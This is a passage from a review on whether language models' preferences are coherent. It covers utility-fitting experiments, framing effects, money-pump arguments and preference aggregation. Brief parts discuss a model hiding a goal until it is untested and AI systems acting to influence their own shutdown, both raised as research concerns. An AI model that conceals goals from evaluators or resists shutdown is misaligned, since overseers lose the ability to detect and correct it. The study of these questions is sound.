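| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models a lot but lowered GLM-4.5's. The runs with reasoning also used a differently worded prompt, which may account for some of the change.

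When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two versions of the same outcome, even the weakest model, Ministral 3B, picked the better one 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 99 per cent of the time. The models had trouble when they compared those versions with something else.

The percentages are hard to interpret because a curve fails if it dips even slightly but passes if it is completely flat. A model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, so its high score may partly reflect choices that barely respond to the feature. The version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first stage of training scored 10.1 per cent, although rising curves fitted its choices about as well as any model's. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting 20 answers, so even a minute dip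 lowered its score.

Some of the failures may also be gaps in the models' preferences. Someone torn between law and music might take law over music one day and music over better-paid law the next, without having cyclic preferences. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree a lot, and best on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually chose decisively, which seems to be evidence against gaps, but they had set the models to always give their most probable answer, which makes a slight leaning look like a firm preference.

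These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Across the 16 configurations, the best-fitting rising curves explained an average of 93 per cent of the variation. A utility function can therefore capture the general direction of a model's choices and still be unreliable about outcomes close together.

### One ranking or several

Thurstone's model treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

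In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. Keeping the wording and the order of the options fixed did not remove the violations. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several coherent rankings, learned from the many people who wrote its training text. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. Describing the choices in the car dilemmas took one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, the equivalent of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and about 2.6 for the pooled answers of human participants.

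However, strong stochastic transitivity can fail under a single ranking if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Weak stochastic transitivity is a fairer test in such cases, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies it to judgments about seven moral principles. The factual questions also cast doubt on the idea that each ranking is a set of values. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about half-lives took about four rankings, and describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took nearly five, though each question has only one correct order. The extra rankings must describe patterns of error, and some of the rankings found in the moral dilemmas may too.

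Language models are also inconsistent when asked for numbers instead of choices. Some software agents ask a language model how much a user would pay for something and use the answers to estimate the user's utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this method with six language models and examples involving flights, apartments and hotels. Even the best-fitting utility function left large and persistent inconsistencies. An agent that relies on such a function may therefore act on preferences that its own estimates contradict.

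### The same options presented differently

To produce each word, or part of a word, a language model scores every entry *i* in its vocabulary. It then picks one at random with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where *u*ᵢ is the entry's score and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out, this is a random utility model. It is in fact Luce's rule, with exp(*u*/τ) as the value of each option. Any language model fits the formula on any single menu, so the fit is no evidence of preferences. What needs testing is whether an option keeps its relative score when the rest of the question changes.

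Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For most tests, they averaged over both orders of the options to cancel any bias towards the option listed first or second.

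After this correction, every model favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. When they were offered the same portfolio twice, under the labels A and B, most strongly favoured one label. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.000, while Llama 3.1 8B did best at 0.836. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse also shifted the odds between the original two. Scores for resisting this shift ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

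Buchanan and Foster note that a bias towards one label does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It can still decide the choice when they are different but about equally good. The order of the options is a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense, and averaging over both orders removes its effect, much as an economist might subtract the extra weight a saver gives to the default pension plan. The high transitivity scores describe these averaged preferences, whereas a user who asks once, in one order, gets an answer that still includes the effect of order.

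### Rewards that do not motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, using DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices between policies and between saving various people or animals. These utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any model and topic was 0.889.

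Next, the researchers asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, all for an imaginary competition. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

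Excluding ties, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

The models could have written better entries than they did. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, with reliable gains in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2 per cent. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no cause at stake, so what winning would pay for did affect how well the models did.

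Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice do not work as incentives. But a model might also fail to respond to an incentive because it doesn't believe in the sponsor, or because it learned in training to put the same effort into any acceptable request. The effect of harmful causes doesn't rule this out, since developers train models to resist harmful requests whatever the reward.

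Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions that still required the model to name a preferred option, so success there does not contradict this result. Similarly, an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman review, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### Training models to be coherent

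Developers can also train a model to follow a chosen utility function. Buchanan and Foster gave Llama 3.1 8B a formula that subtracts β times a measure of risk from a portfolio's expected return, and adjusted the model until its odds of choosing each portfolio matched the formula. They set β to 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On new menus, the two versions' choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. Both versions also treated identical portfolios almost equally. The score for not being swayed by an irrelevant third portfolio rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the first version but fell to 0.800 in the second.

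*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes rewarding a model for coherence without choosing a utility function for it. A developer would give the model a role and a series of budgets, let it divide the money among goods, and calculate the CCEI of its purchases. Training would then add a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the model's other objectives. If the purchases satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them. The method needs no human judgments of which answers are right, and if the developer describes the same budget in different words, the penalty also covers inconsistency between wordings. Andrews also suggests a penalty for incoherent probabilities, equal to the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them.

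Andrews proves that if prices are drawn at random, ties in cost will almost never cause the CCEI to miss a violation. But the CCEI has other weaknesses. It depends only on the worst cycle, so removing any other cycle through training would not lower the penalty. A model could also avoid the penalty by always spending its whole budget on the first good. And simple tests may leave little to penalize, since GPT-3.5 already averaged a CCEI above 0.997 in a 2023 experiment with two goods. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals, so the penalty can only supplement other training.

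Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that the penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how much weight to give it. They use coherent examples instead, though their aim is to predict what people will buy. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on 40,000 simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP, then tested it on the 154 people who had divided money between three assets. The training cut its prediction error by 31 per cent for the next round and by 17 to 18 per cent over longer periods, even though few of those people satisfied GARP. But the simulated data also trained the model on prices and budgets, so comparing it with the original version does not show how much of the gain came from coherence.

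Training can also damage coherence. Researchers sometimes give a model false beliefs by training it on invented documents. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the decisiveness of a model's choices between outcomes, using a Thurstone fit and a scale from 0 (always even odds) to 100 (always certain). The score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The drop was smaller when they trained an earlier version of each model on the documents and then transferred the changes to the finished model. A low score can mean indifference as well as contradiction, but the documents gave the models no reason to become indifferent to hundreds of unrelated outcomes.

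### The "Hot Mess" dispute

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something that does not involve preferences. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. To find out, they ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

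Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

This share is easiest to interpret for a test that a program either passes or fails. If the model's programs pass with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*. Over many tests, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed.

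Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. It rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same task also varied more, although they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but as much or more on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues took the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

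In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that this measure has little to do with what incoherence ordinarily means. A nearly flawless model can score close to 1 if its rare mistakes vary, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Bias may also come from a lack of ability, so it does not show that the model is pursuing a goal. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argued that even if one accepted the measure, the experiments would not settle the paper's conclusion.

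Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

Sohl-Dickstein still defended the main argument. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unintended outcome, which would count as bias under the measure. He also considers trends measured in real models a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. But tests would reveal the bias only if the model acted on its hidden goal during testing.

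The finding about long tasks is useful to anyone deciding whether to let a model try again. It is compatible with the evidence that utility functions fit models' choices, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes on a long task.

### What a good fit shows

When utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predict 94 per cent of the rest, the choices are clearly not arbitrary. One number per outcome is enough to predict most of the model's choices across thousands of untested pairs. This helps researchers find biases, such as the unequal value that GPT-4o's choices put on lives in different countries, even though the model's answers to direct questions may contradict them.

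A language model's answers about which outcome is preferable can fit a utility function even if the model doesn't want the outcomes with high utility. The answers might instead express a judgment about what people tend to prefer, or what a helpful assistant ought to say. In the analysis by Chawla and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B's answers about which of two cities is larger also fit a single ranking, but this isn't evidence that it wants cities to be large.

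Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity using a linear formula, and in larger models this worked almost as well as fitting the choices directly. So the models contain information about the ranking, but that doesn't settle whether the ranking works as a set of goals either, since they might equally contain information about the sizes of cities. To show that it does, researchers would have to find the ranking affecting what a model does when nobody is asking it to compare outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman looked for such an effect in the quality of the models' writing and did not find one.

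## Whether incoherent agents have reason to become coherent

A long-standing argument says that incoherent agents have a practical reason to change, because their preferences can cost them things they value:

1. If an agent does not maximize expected utility, someone can lead it into a sure loss.
2. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. So capable agents maximize expected utility.

Philosophers use the money-pump argument to show what rationality requires. Gustafsson (2022), for example, uses it to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky used a similar argument to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) tests each step of their argument.

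### Pumping a cycle

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic holds A, and the dean offers to replace it with C for $20, then C with B for another $20, and then B with A for a third $20. The academic likes each new contract enough to pay for it, and ends up with A again and $60 less.

An academic who sees all three offers coming can avoid this by reasoning backwards. At the last offer, the academic would pay to trade B for A, so accepting B means ending up with A. Because the academic prefers C to A, they make the first trade and then stop.

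A different series of offers can make even an academic with foresight lose money. Suppose the academic holds A, and the dean first asks for $20 to end the meeting. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if the academic refuses again, C for A. The academic would accept C at the last step. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the dean's opening request a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A, so the academic pays, even though refusing every offer would have kept A without paying.

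Pumps like these work only against cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that transitivity can also fail in other cases, for example when someone prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. In 2010, Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases by replacing the three options with lotteries, which requires a further assumption about how to choose between lotteries.

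### Pumping a gap

Suppose someone has an offer of law+, the better-paid law career. They can trade it for music, and then trade music for law. They have no preference between law+ and music, or between music and law, so they may accept both trades. They would then have law, although they prefer law+ and could have kept it.

Unlike the academic, this person could refuse either trade without acting against a preference. Their preferences allow the loss but do not force it.

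Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argues that no theorem supports the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility risk sure losses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that satisfying its four axioms is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, but it has nothing to do with trades or losses. Other theorems do concern sure losses, but they either apply to beliefs that violate the laws of probability or assume complete and transitive preferences. Getting from sure losses to the axioms requires money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

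Gustafsson's argument for continuity does not involve a sure loss, as Bales notes. It applies, for example, to someone who won't accept any risk of death for ten dollars. If they face a gamble that almost certainly pays ten dollars but carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, they will pay a penny to get the ten dollars safely. They would pay it however small the risk was. That may be unwise, but they get some safety for their penny, so it is not a sure loss.

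Thornley also describes a policy that protects agents with gaps in their preferences. Under it, they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down, so someone who has given up law+ for music will refuse law.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the trades, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Suppose it has turned down law+ and now faces two options, *x* and *y*. The policy rules out *x* because *x* is worse than law+. Choosing *y* would go against a preference only if *y* were worse than *x*. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than law+, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept law+. The academic has no such policy available. A plan to refuse all the dean's offers means turning down C at the last step while preferring it to A.

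The policy makes choices depend on history. A person who has only been offered music and law might take law, but would refuse it after giving up law+. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, but leaves the question open.

### A formal version of the policy

Petersen develops the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent compares whole plans and may choose any plan that is not worse than another available now or earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen. The proof covers agents that re-plan at every step and agents that reason backwards. For the latter, it holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences must not contain a cycle that includes a strict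 preference, but they need not be fully transitive.

One worry is that an agent following such a rule will gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it still had no preference when it set off. If the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, some gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proves that some sets of options will always remain unranked.

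In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, and that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that an agent facing the same choice again might pick differently, which an agent with a strict preference would not do. They disagree partly about what counts as a preference. Wentworth wants to know whether gaps in the agent's preferences affect what it does, while Petersen's results concern what those preferences permit.

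### Committing in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps can gain by filling them. Like the committee with vetoes, the agent in their example accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of starting with law and a 60 per cent chance of starting with music. It then gets one offer, which is music if it has law and law+ if it has music. It has no preference in either case, so it always refuses.

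Before it knows where it will start, the agent could commit itself to trade law for music every time, and music for law+ two times out of three. Its chance of ending up with music is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6, the same as before, but its 40 per cent chance of law has become an equal chance of law+, which is a clear improvement. Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent can make such gains whenever it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. If they are right, only agents that already behave like utility maximizers have nothing to gain.

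Thornley replies in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain is available only because the agent is short-sighted. An agent that compared whole plans would already have rejected the plan of always refusing, without having to change its preferences.

Wentworth answers that real agents seldom know which trades will come up. Thornley would treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose someone who has law can switch to music now, with an even chance of later being able to swap music for law+. If they would make that swap, switching to music gives them a lottery with an even chance of law+ or music. If they prefer this lottery to law, they will switch. If they have no preference between the two, keeping law is not a mistake by their own standards.

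Another commenter thought that keeping law would still be a mistake, since taking music sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse. Thornley responds that this principle leads to a cycle. A plus sign marks a slightly better version of a career and a minus sign a slightly worse one. Under this principle, music beats a coin toss that gives music− on heads and law+ on tails, because music is better than music− and not worse than law+. In the same way, that toss beats law, law beats a toss between law− and music+, and this second toss beats music.

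The remaining case is an agent that can't foresee trades. It never finds out that it missed law+, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer or a training process might still have reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepts this, but points out that filling gaps doesn't always help. Suppose those who take music are as likely to be offered law+ later as those who take law are to be offered music+. A short-sighted agent will then miss an improvement half the time, whichever career it prefers.

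Thornley concedes that gaps may not last, even if they expose an agent to no sure loss. An agent has reason to protect its preferences, because changing them would lead it to make choices that it now considers worse. It has no such reason to protect a gap. If an agent with a gap between law and music came to prefer law, it would choose law, which it doesn't now consider worse than music. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to build AI systems with gaps between being shut down sooner and later, so that they won't use resources to influence when they are shut down.

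Gaps also cause a problem besides losses. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, independence conflicts with negative dominance. Negative dominance requires that an agent that prefers one lottery to another also prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The agent choosing among three jobs earlier violates this requirement, because a coin toss between law and music beat the compromise job at every weight, although the agent preferred neither law nor music to the compromise. The paper favours keeping negative dominance and giving up independence.

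### Whether capable agents avoid sure losses

Bales doubts that capable agents will avoid every possible sure loss. Company boards compete fiercely, yet they decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic group preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Presumably the cycles do little harm in practice, or voting has advantages that make up for them.

An exploitable preference does no harm unless something exploits it. A deliberate exploiter must know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and have the means. The academic's cycle is harmless if no dean ever controls all three contracts. Coherent agents can also still be exploited by people who lie to them, threaten them or trade stocks with them using better information.

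Coherence also has drawbacks. The effort needed to remove every inconsistency could go into improving other abilities, and calculating expected utilities exactly is impractical for any agent with a detailed picture of the world. An agent with cyclic preferences may also have reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its successor keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, although the original agent prefers C.

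Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably pushes AI systems towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet, but may not bring them close to it. Evidence from language models is consistent with such a push but leaves its strength uncertain. Larger models had fewer preference cycles in one experiment, but coherence did not increase steadily with size in another.

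### Pressure towards coherence

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways pressure toward coherence could work. An incoherent agent might make itself more coherent, the people or processes that produce it might do so, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace was responding to Shah's point that any behaviour, even a robot's twitching, fits some utility function. An agent can have conflicting preferences even if its behaviour looks coherent. For example, a software assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accept a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user would then be paying $6 for a membership that can't be used in the mornings. Some odd utility function would fit these purchases. But if the assistant actually cares about the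 user's money and gym access, and weighs them differently each time, it has reason to change.

Grace expects agents that become coherent to stay much as they were but waste less. An agent that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to develop a preference for the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. But nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. People still make the incoherent choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

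Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent's own standards must lead it to want to become coherent. The academic who goes round the cycle loses $60, but saw each trade as an improvement worth paying for. Why should the loss count for more than the improvements? Incoherence can also spread. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can follow those indifferences and treat $1 and $2 as equally good. It could then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

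One reply is that the academic can compare making all the trades with making none, and surely prefers A to A with $60 less. This is a good reason to stop paying the dean, provided that the direct comparison counts for more than the chain of trades, but it doesn't settle which of the three preferences to give up. Strengths of preference could help with that choice. If the agent with the four flats has to break its cycle, reversing its preference for C over A contradicts the fewest of its choices, because it chose C only six times out of ten.

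Others question whether an agent has to be coherent across everything it does. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim discusses an experiment in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with five. Most chose the higher salary. But when asked what salary would make a job with five days' holiday as good as the first job, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite preference. Kim thinks that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand. Full coherence would require them to evaluate every possible state of the world, which nobody can do. On Kim's view, rationality requires coherence only relative to particular goals, and people can meet this requirement to different degrees.

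### The rate of sure loss

If coherence comes in degrees, the size of a sure loss might measure it. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) develops such a measure for beliefs, which are coherent when they obey the laws of probability.

Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both bets receives 1.10 and pays out exactly 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the weather. If the bets were ten times as large, the agent would lose 1, but its beliefs would be no less coherent. Schervish and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets.

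They consider three ways to measure the size of one bet, and two ways to combine the sizes of several. For the rain bets, these give six different rates:

| Size of a single bet | Loss divided by total size | Loss divided by largest size |
|---|---|---|
| The amount it pays | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The most the agent can lose on it | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| The most the other side can lose on it | 0.11 | 0.20 |

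The choice of what to divide the loss by can also affect comparisons between agents. Suppose one agent would pay £1.01 for a voucher worth exactly £1, and another would pay £2 for it. If we divide by the most that each agent can lose, both have a rate of 1, because each is certain to lose that amount. If we divide by the voucher's value, the rates are 0.01 and 1. The money pump index for shoppers depends on a similar choice, since it divides the loss by total spending.

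### Getting closer to coherent beliefs

For an agent that can't become fully coherent, a rate of sure loss is useful only if reducing it brings some benefit. In 2017 Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that if an agent moves its beliefs in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, the beliefs become more accurate whatever turns out to be true, and the agent becomes less vulnerable to sure losses.

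The rain bets show how this works. If we treat the prices as degrees of belief, we can measure their inaccuracy by squaring each belief's distance from the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't) and adding the two squares. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain. Moving to them lowers the inaccuracy from 0.410 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Moving halfway brings three quarters of this improvement and halves the sure loss.

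The guarantee doesn't cover every move towards coherence. Beliefs of 0.05 and 0.95 are perfectly coherent, but much less accurate than the original ones if it rains.

Reducing sure loss can also lead to worse decisions. Konek discusses an example in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, but his degree of belief is 0.2 for both heads and tails. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he uses his belief about heads to choose between two bets. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At 0.2 he correctly takes the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he moves toward the nearest coherent beliefs, he switches to the first bet once his belief in heads passes 1/3, although that bet is worth only 3.8. He would do better to keep 0.2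 for heads and raise tails to 0.8. Konek concludes that the size of a sure loss is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action.

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic accepts that getting closer to coherence is worthwhile as protection against sure losses, but disputes the argument from accuracy. Babic imagines two people with incoherent beliefs about the bias of a coin, the first closer to coherence than the second. They toss the coin once and both update by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs on new evidence. The first person is still closer to coherence if the coin lands heads, but the second is closer if it lands tails. Babic objects that a judgment about which of them is more rational should not depend on the toss, since both responded properly to the evidence.

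The objection assumes that incoherent people should update without rescaling their beliefs so that they add up to 1. If they did rescale, both people in Babic's example would be coherent after the first toss. But one could hardly recommend rescaling to people who are incoherent because they can't do all the calculations.

### From beliefs to preferences

These results are about beliefs, and they do not show that an agent with cyclic preferences benefits from making them less cyclic. Extending the results to preferences would require a measure of how far preferences are from coherence, a measure of sure loss, a proof that moving towards the nearest coherent preferences reduces that loss, and a counterpart to accuracy.

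Existing measures of distance from coherence include the swaps index and the cyclic part in HodgeRank. For purchases, Lanier and colleagues measure sure loss by the most that an arbitrageur could extract.

The proof is simple if strengths of preference are amounts of money. Suppose the margins between the flats were what the agent would pay, in thousands of pounds, to swap one flat for another. It would pay 0.6 to move from B to A, 0.2 from A to C and 0.4 from C to B, losing 1.2 each time around the loop. HodgeRank splits these amounts into differences between scores, which add up to zero around any loop, and leftovers, which account for the whole loss. Moving halfway to the consistent part halves the leftovers, which reduces the loss to 0.6. The real margins are only frequencies of choice, so they don't show what the agent would pay.

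The hardest part of extending the argument from beliefs to preferences is finding a replacement for accuracy. Tomorrow's weather will show how accurate beliefs about rain were, but no similar event will show whether the agent was right to prefer flat A to flat C. One could judge its preferences by what is good for it, or by what it would prefer after careful reflection, but either standard would need its own defence. Without a defended standard, an agent that removes some of the cycles in its preferences can expect to lose less money to arbitrageurs, but has no guarantee of ending up in a better flat.

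## Combining partly coherent preferences across people

Two friends who want to share a flat need a way to combine their preferences. If both sets of preferences are coherent, the usual method is to multiply each friend's utility by a weight and add the results. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known justification for this method, a theorem that assumes everyone's preferences are coherent.

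### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Each member of a group has preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so does the group. Call the members' utility functions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and the group's *u*₀. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the theorem in two parts:

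- Pareto indifference means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It holds exactly when *u*₀ = θ₁*u*₁ + θ₂*u*₂ + … + γ for some weights θ and some constant γ.
- Pareto preference means that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do. It holds exactly when the same formula works without negative weights.

The group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, plus a constant. If two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each member's expected utility and also the group's, and only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages in this way.

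This argument fails when people are only partly coherent. Someone with gaps in their preferences has no single expected utility to put into the sum, and someone who violates independence has no utility function whose expected value represents their preferences.

Even for coherent people, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double one friend's utilities and halve that friend's weight, the group's preferences stay the same. To choose weights, the friends need a common scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then weights everyone equally. It derives this rule from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for the group, a Pareto condition, equal treatment of the members, and a limit on which other options may influence a comparison. But the rule gives a traveller who would love Cardiff and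 hate Amsterdam the same influence as one who finds every city bearable.

### Members with gaps

Suppose the friends, Ana and Ben, are choosing between a small central flat and a spacious suburban one. The central flat scores 8 for location and 3 for space, and the suburban flat scores 3 and 8. For someone who gives location a weight of *w* and space a weight of 1 − *w*, the value of the central flat minus that of the suburban flat is 10*w* − 5. Neither friend has an exact weight, so we can represent each by a set of utility functions, one for every weight in a range. We also assume that the two friends' utility scales are comparable.

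| | Weight on location | Advantage of the central flat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben | 0.3 to 0.6 | −2 to 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | all combinations | −1 to 4 |

Ana prefers the central flat, and Ben's preferences leave the flats unranked. Danan and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, Pareto preference holds exactly when each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with no negative weights. The group may have one such function or several.

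This leaves Ana and Ben a lot of freedom. If they use every combination with equal weights, the central flat's advantage runs from −1 to 4, so Ben's gap becomes a gap for the pair. If they use only Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.5, the advantage is 2 and the gap disappears. A group can therefore have complete preferences even if none of its members do. People with complete preferences can also form a group with incomplete ones, if the group is undecided about how to weight its members' preferences.

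Ana and Ben could also use only her 0.6 and his 0.3. The central flat's advantage is then 1 − 2 = −1, so as a pair they prefer the suburban flat, although Ana prefers the central one and Ben has no preference. Pareto preference allows this because it applies only when every member ranks the two options.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add the condition that if no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not either. Neither Ana nor Ben finds the suburban flat at least as good as the central one, so the pair can't either. Assuming that all the members' utility functions agree on the order of at least one pair of outcomes, they prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every combination of the members' functions, the group has a function that is a weighted sum of them. The group therefore can't ignore any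 combination. Together with Pareto preference, the condition also ensures that if all the members have the same set of utility functions, the group has that set too.

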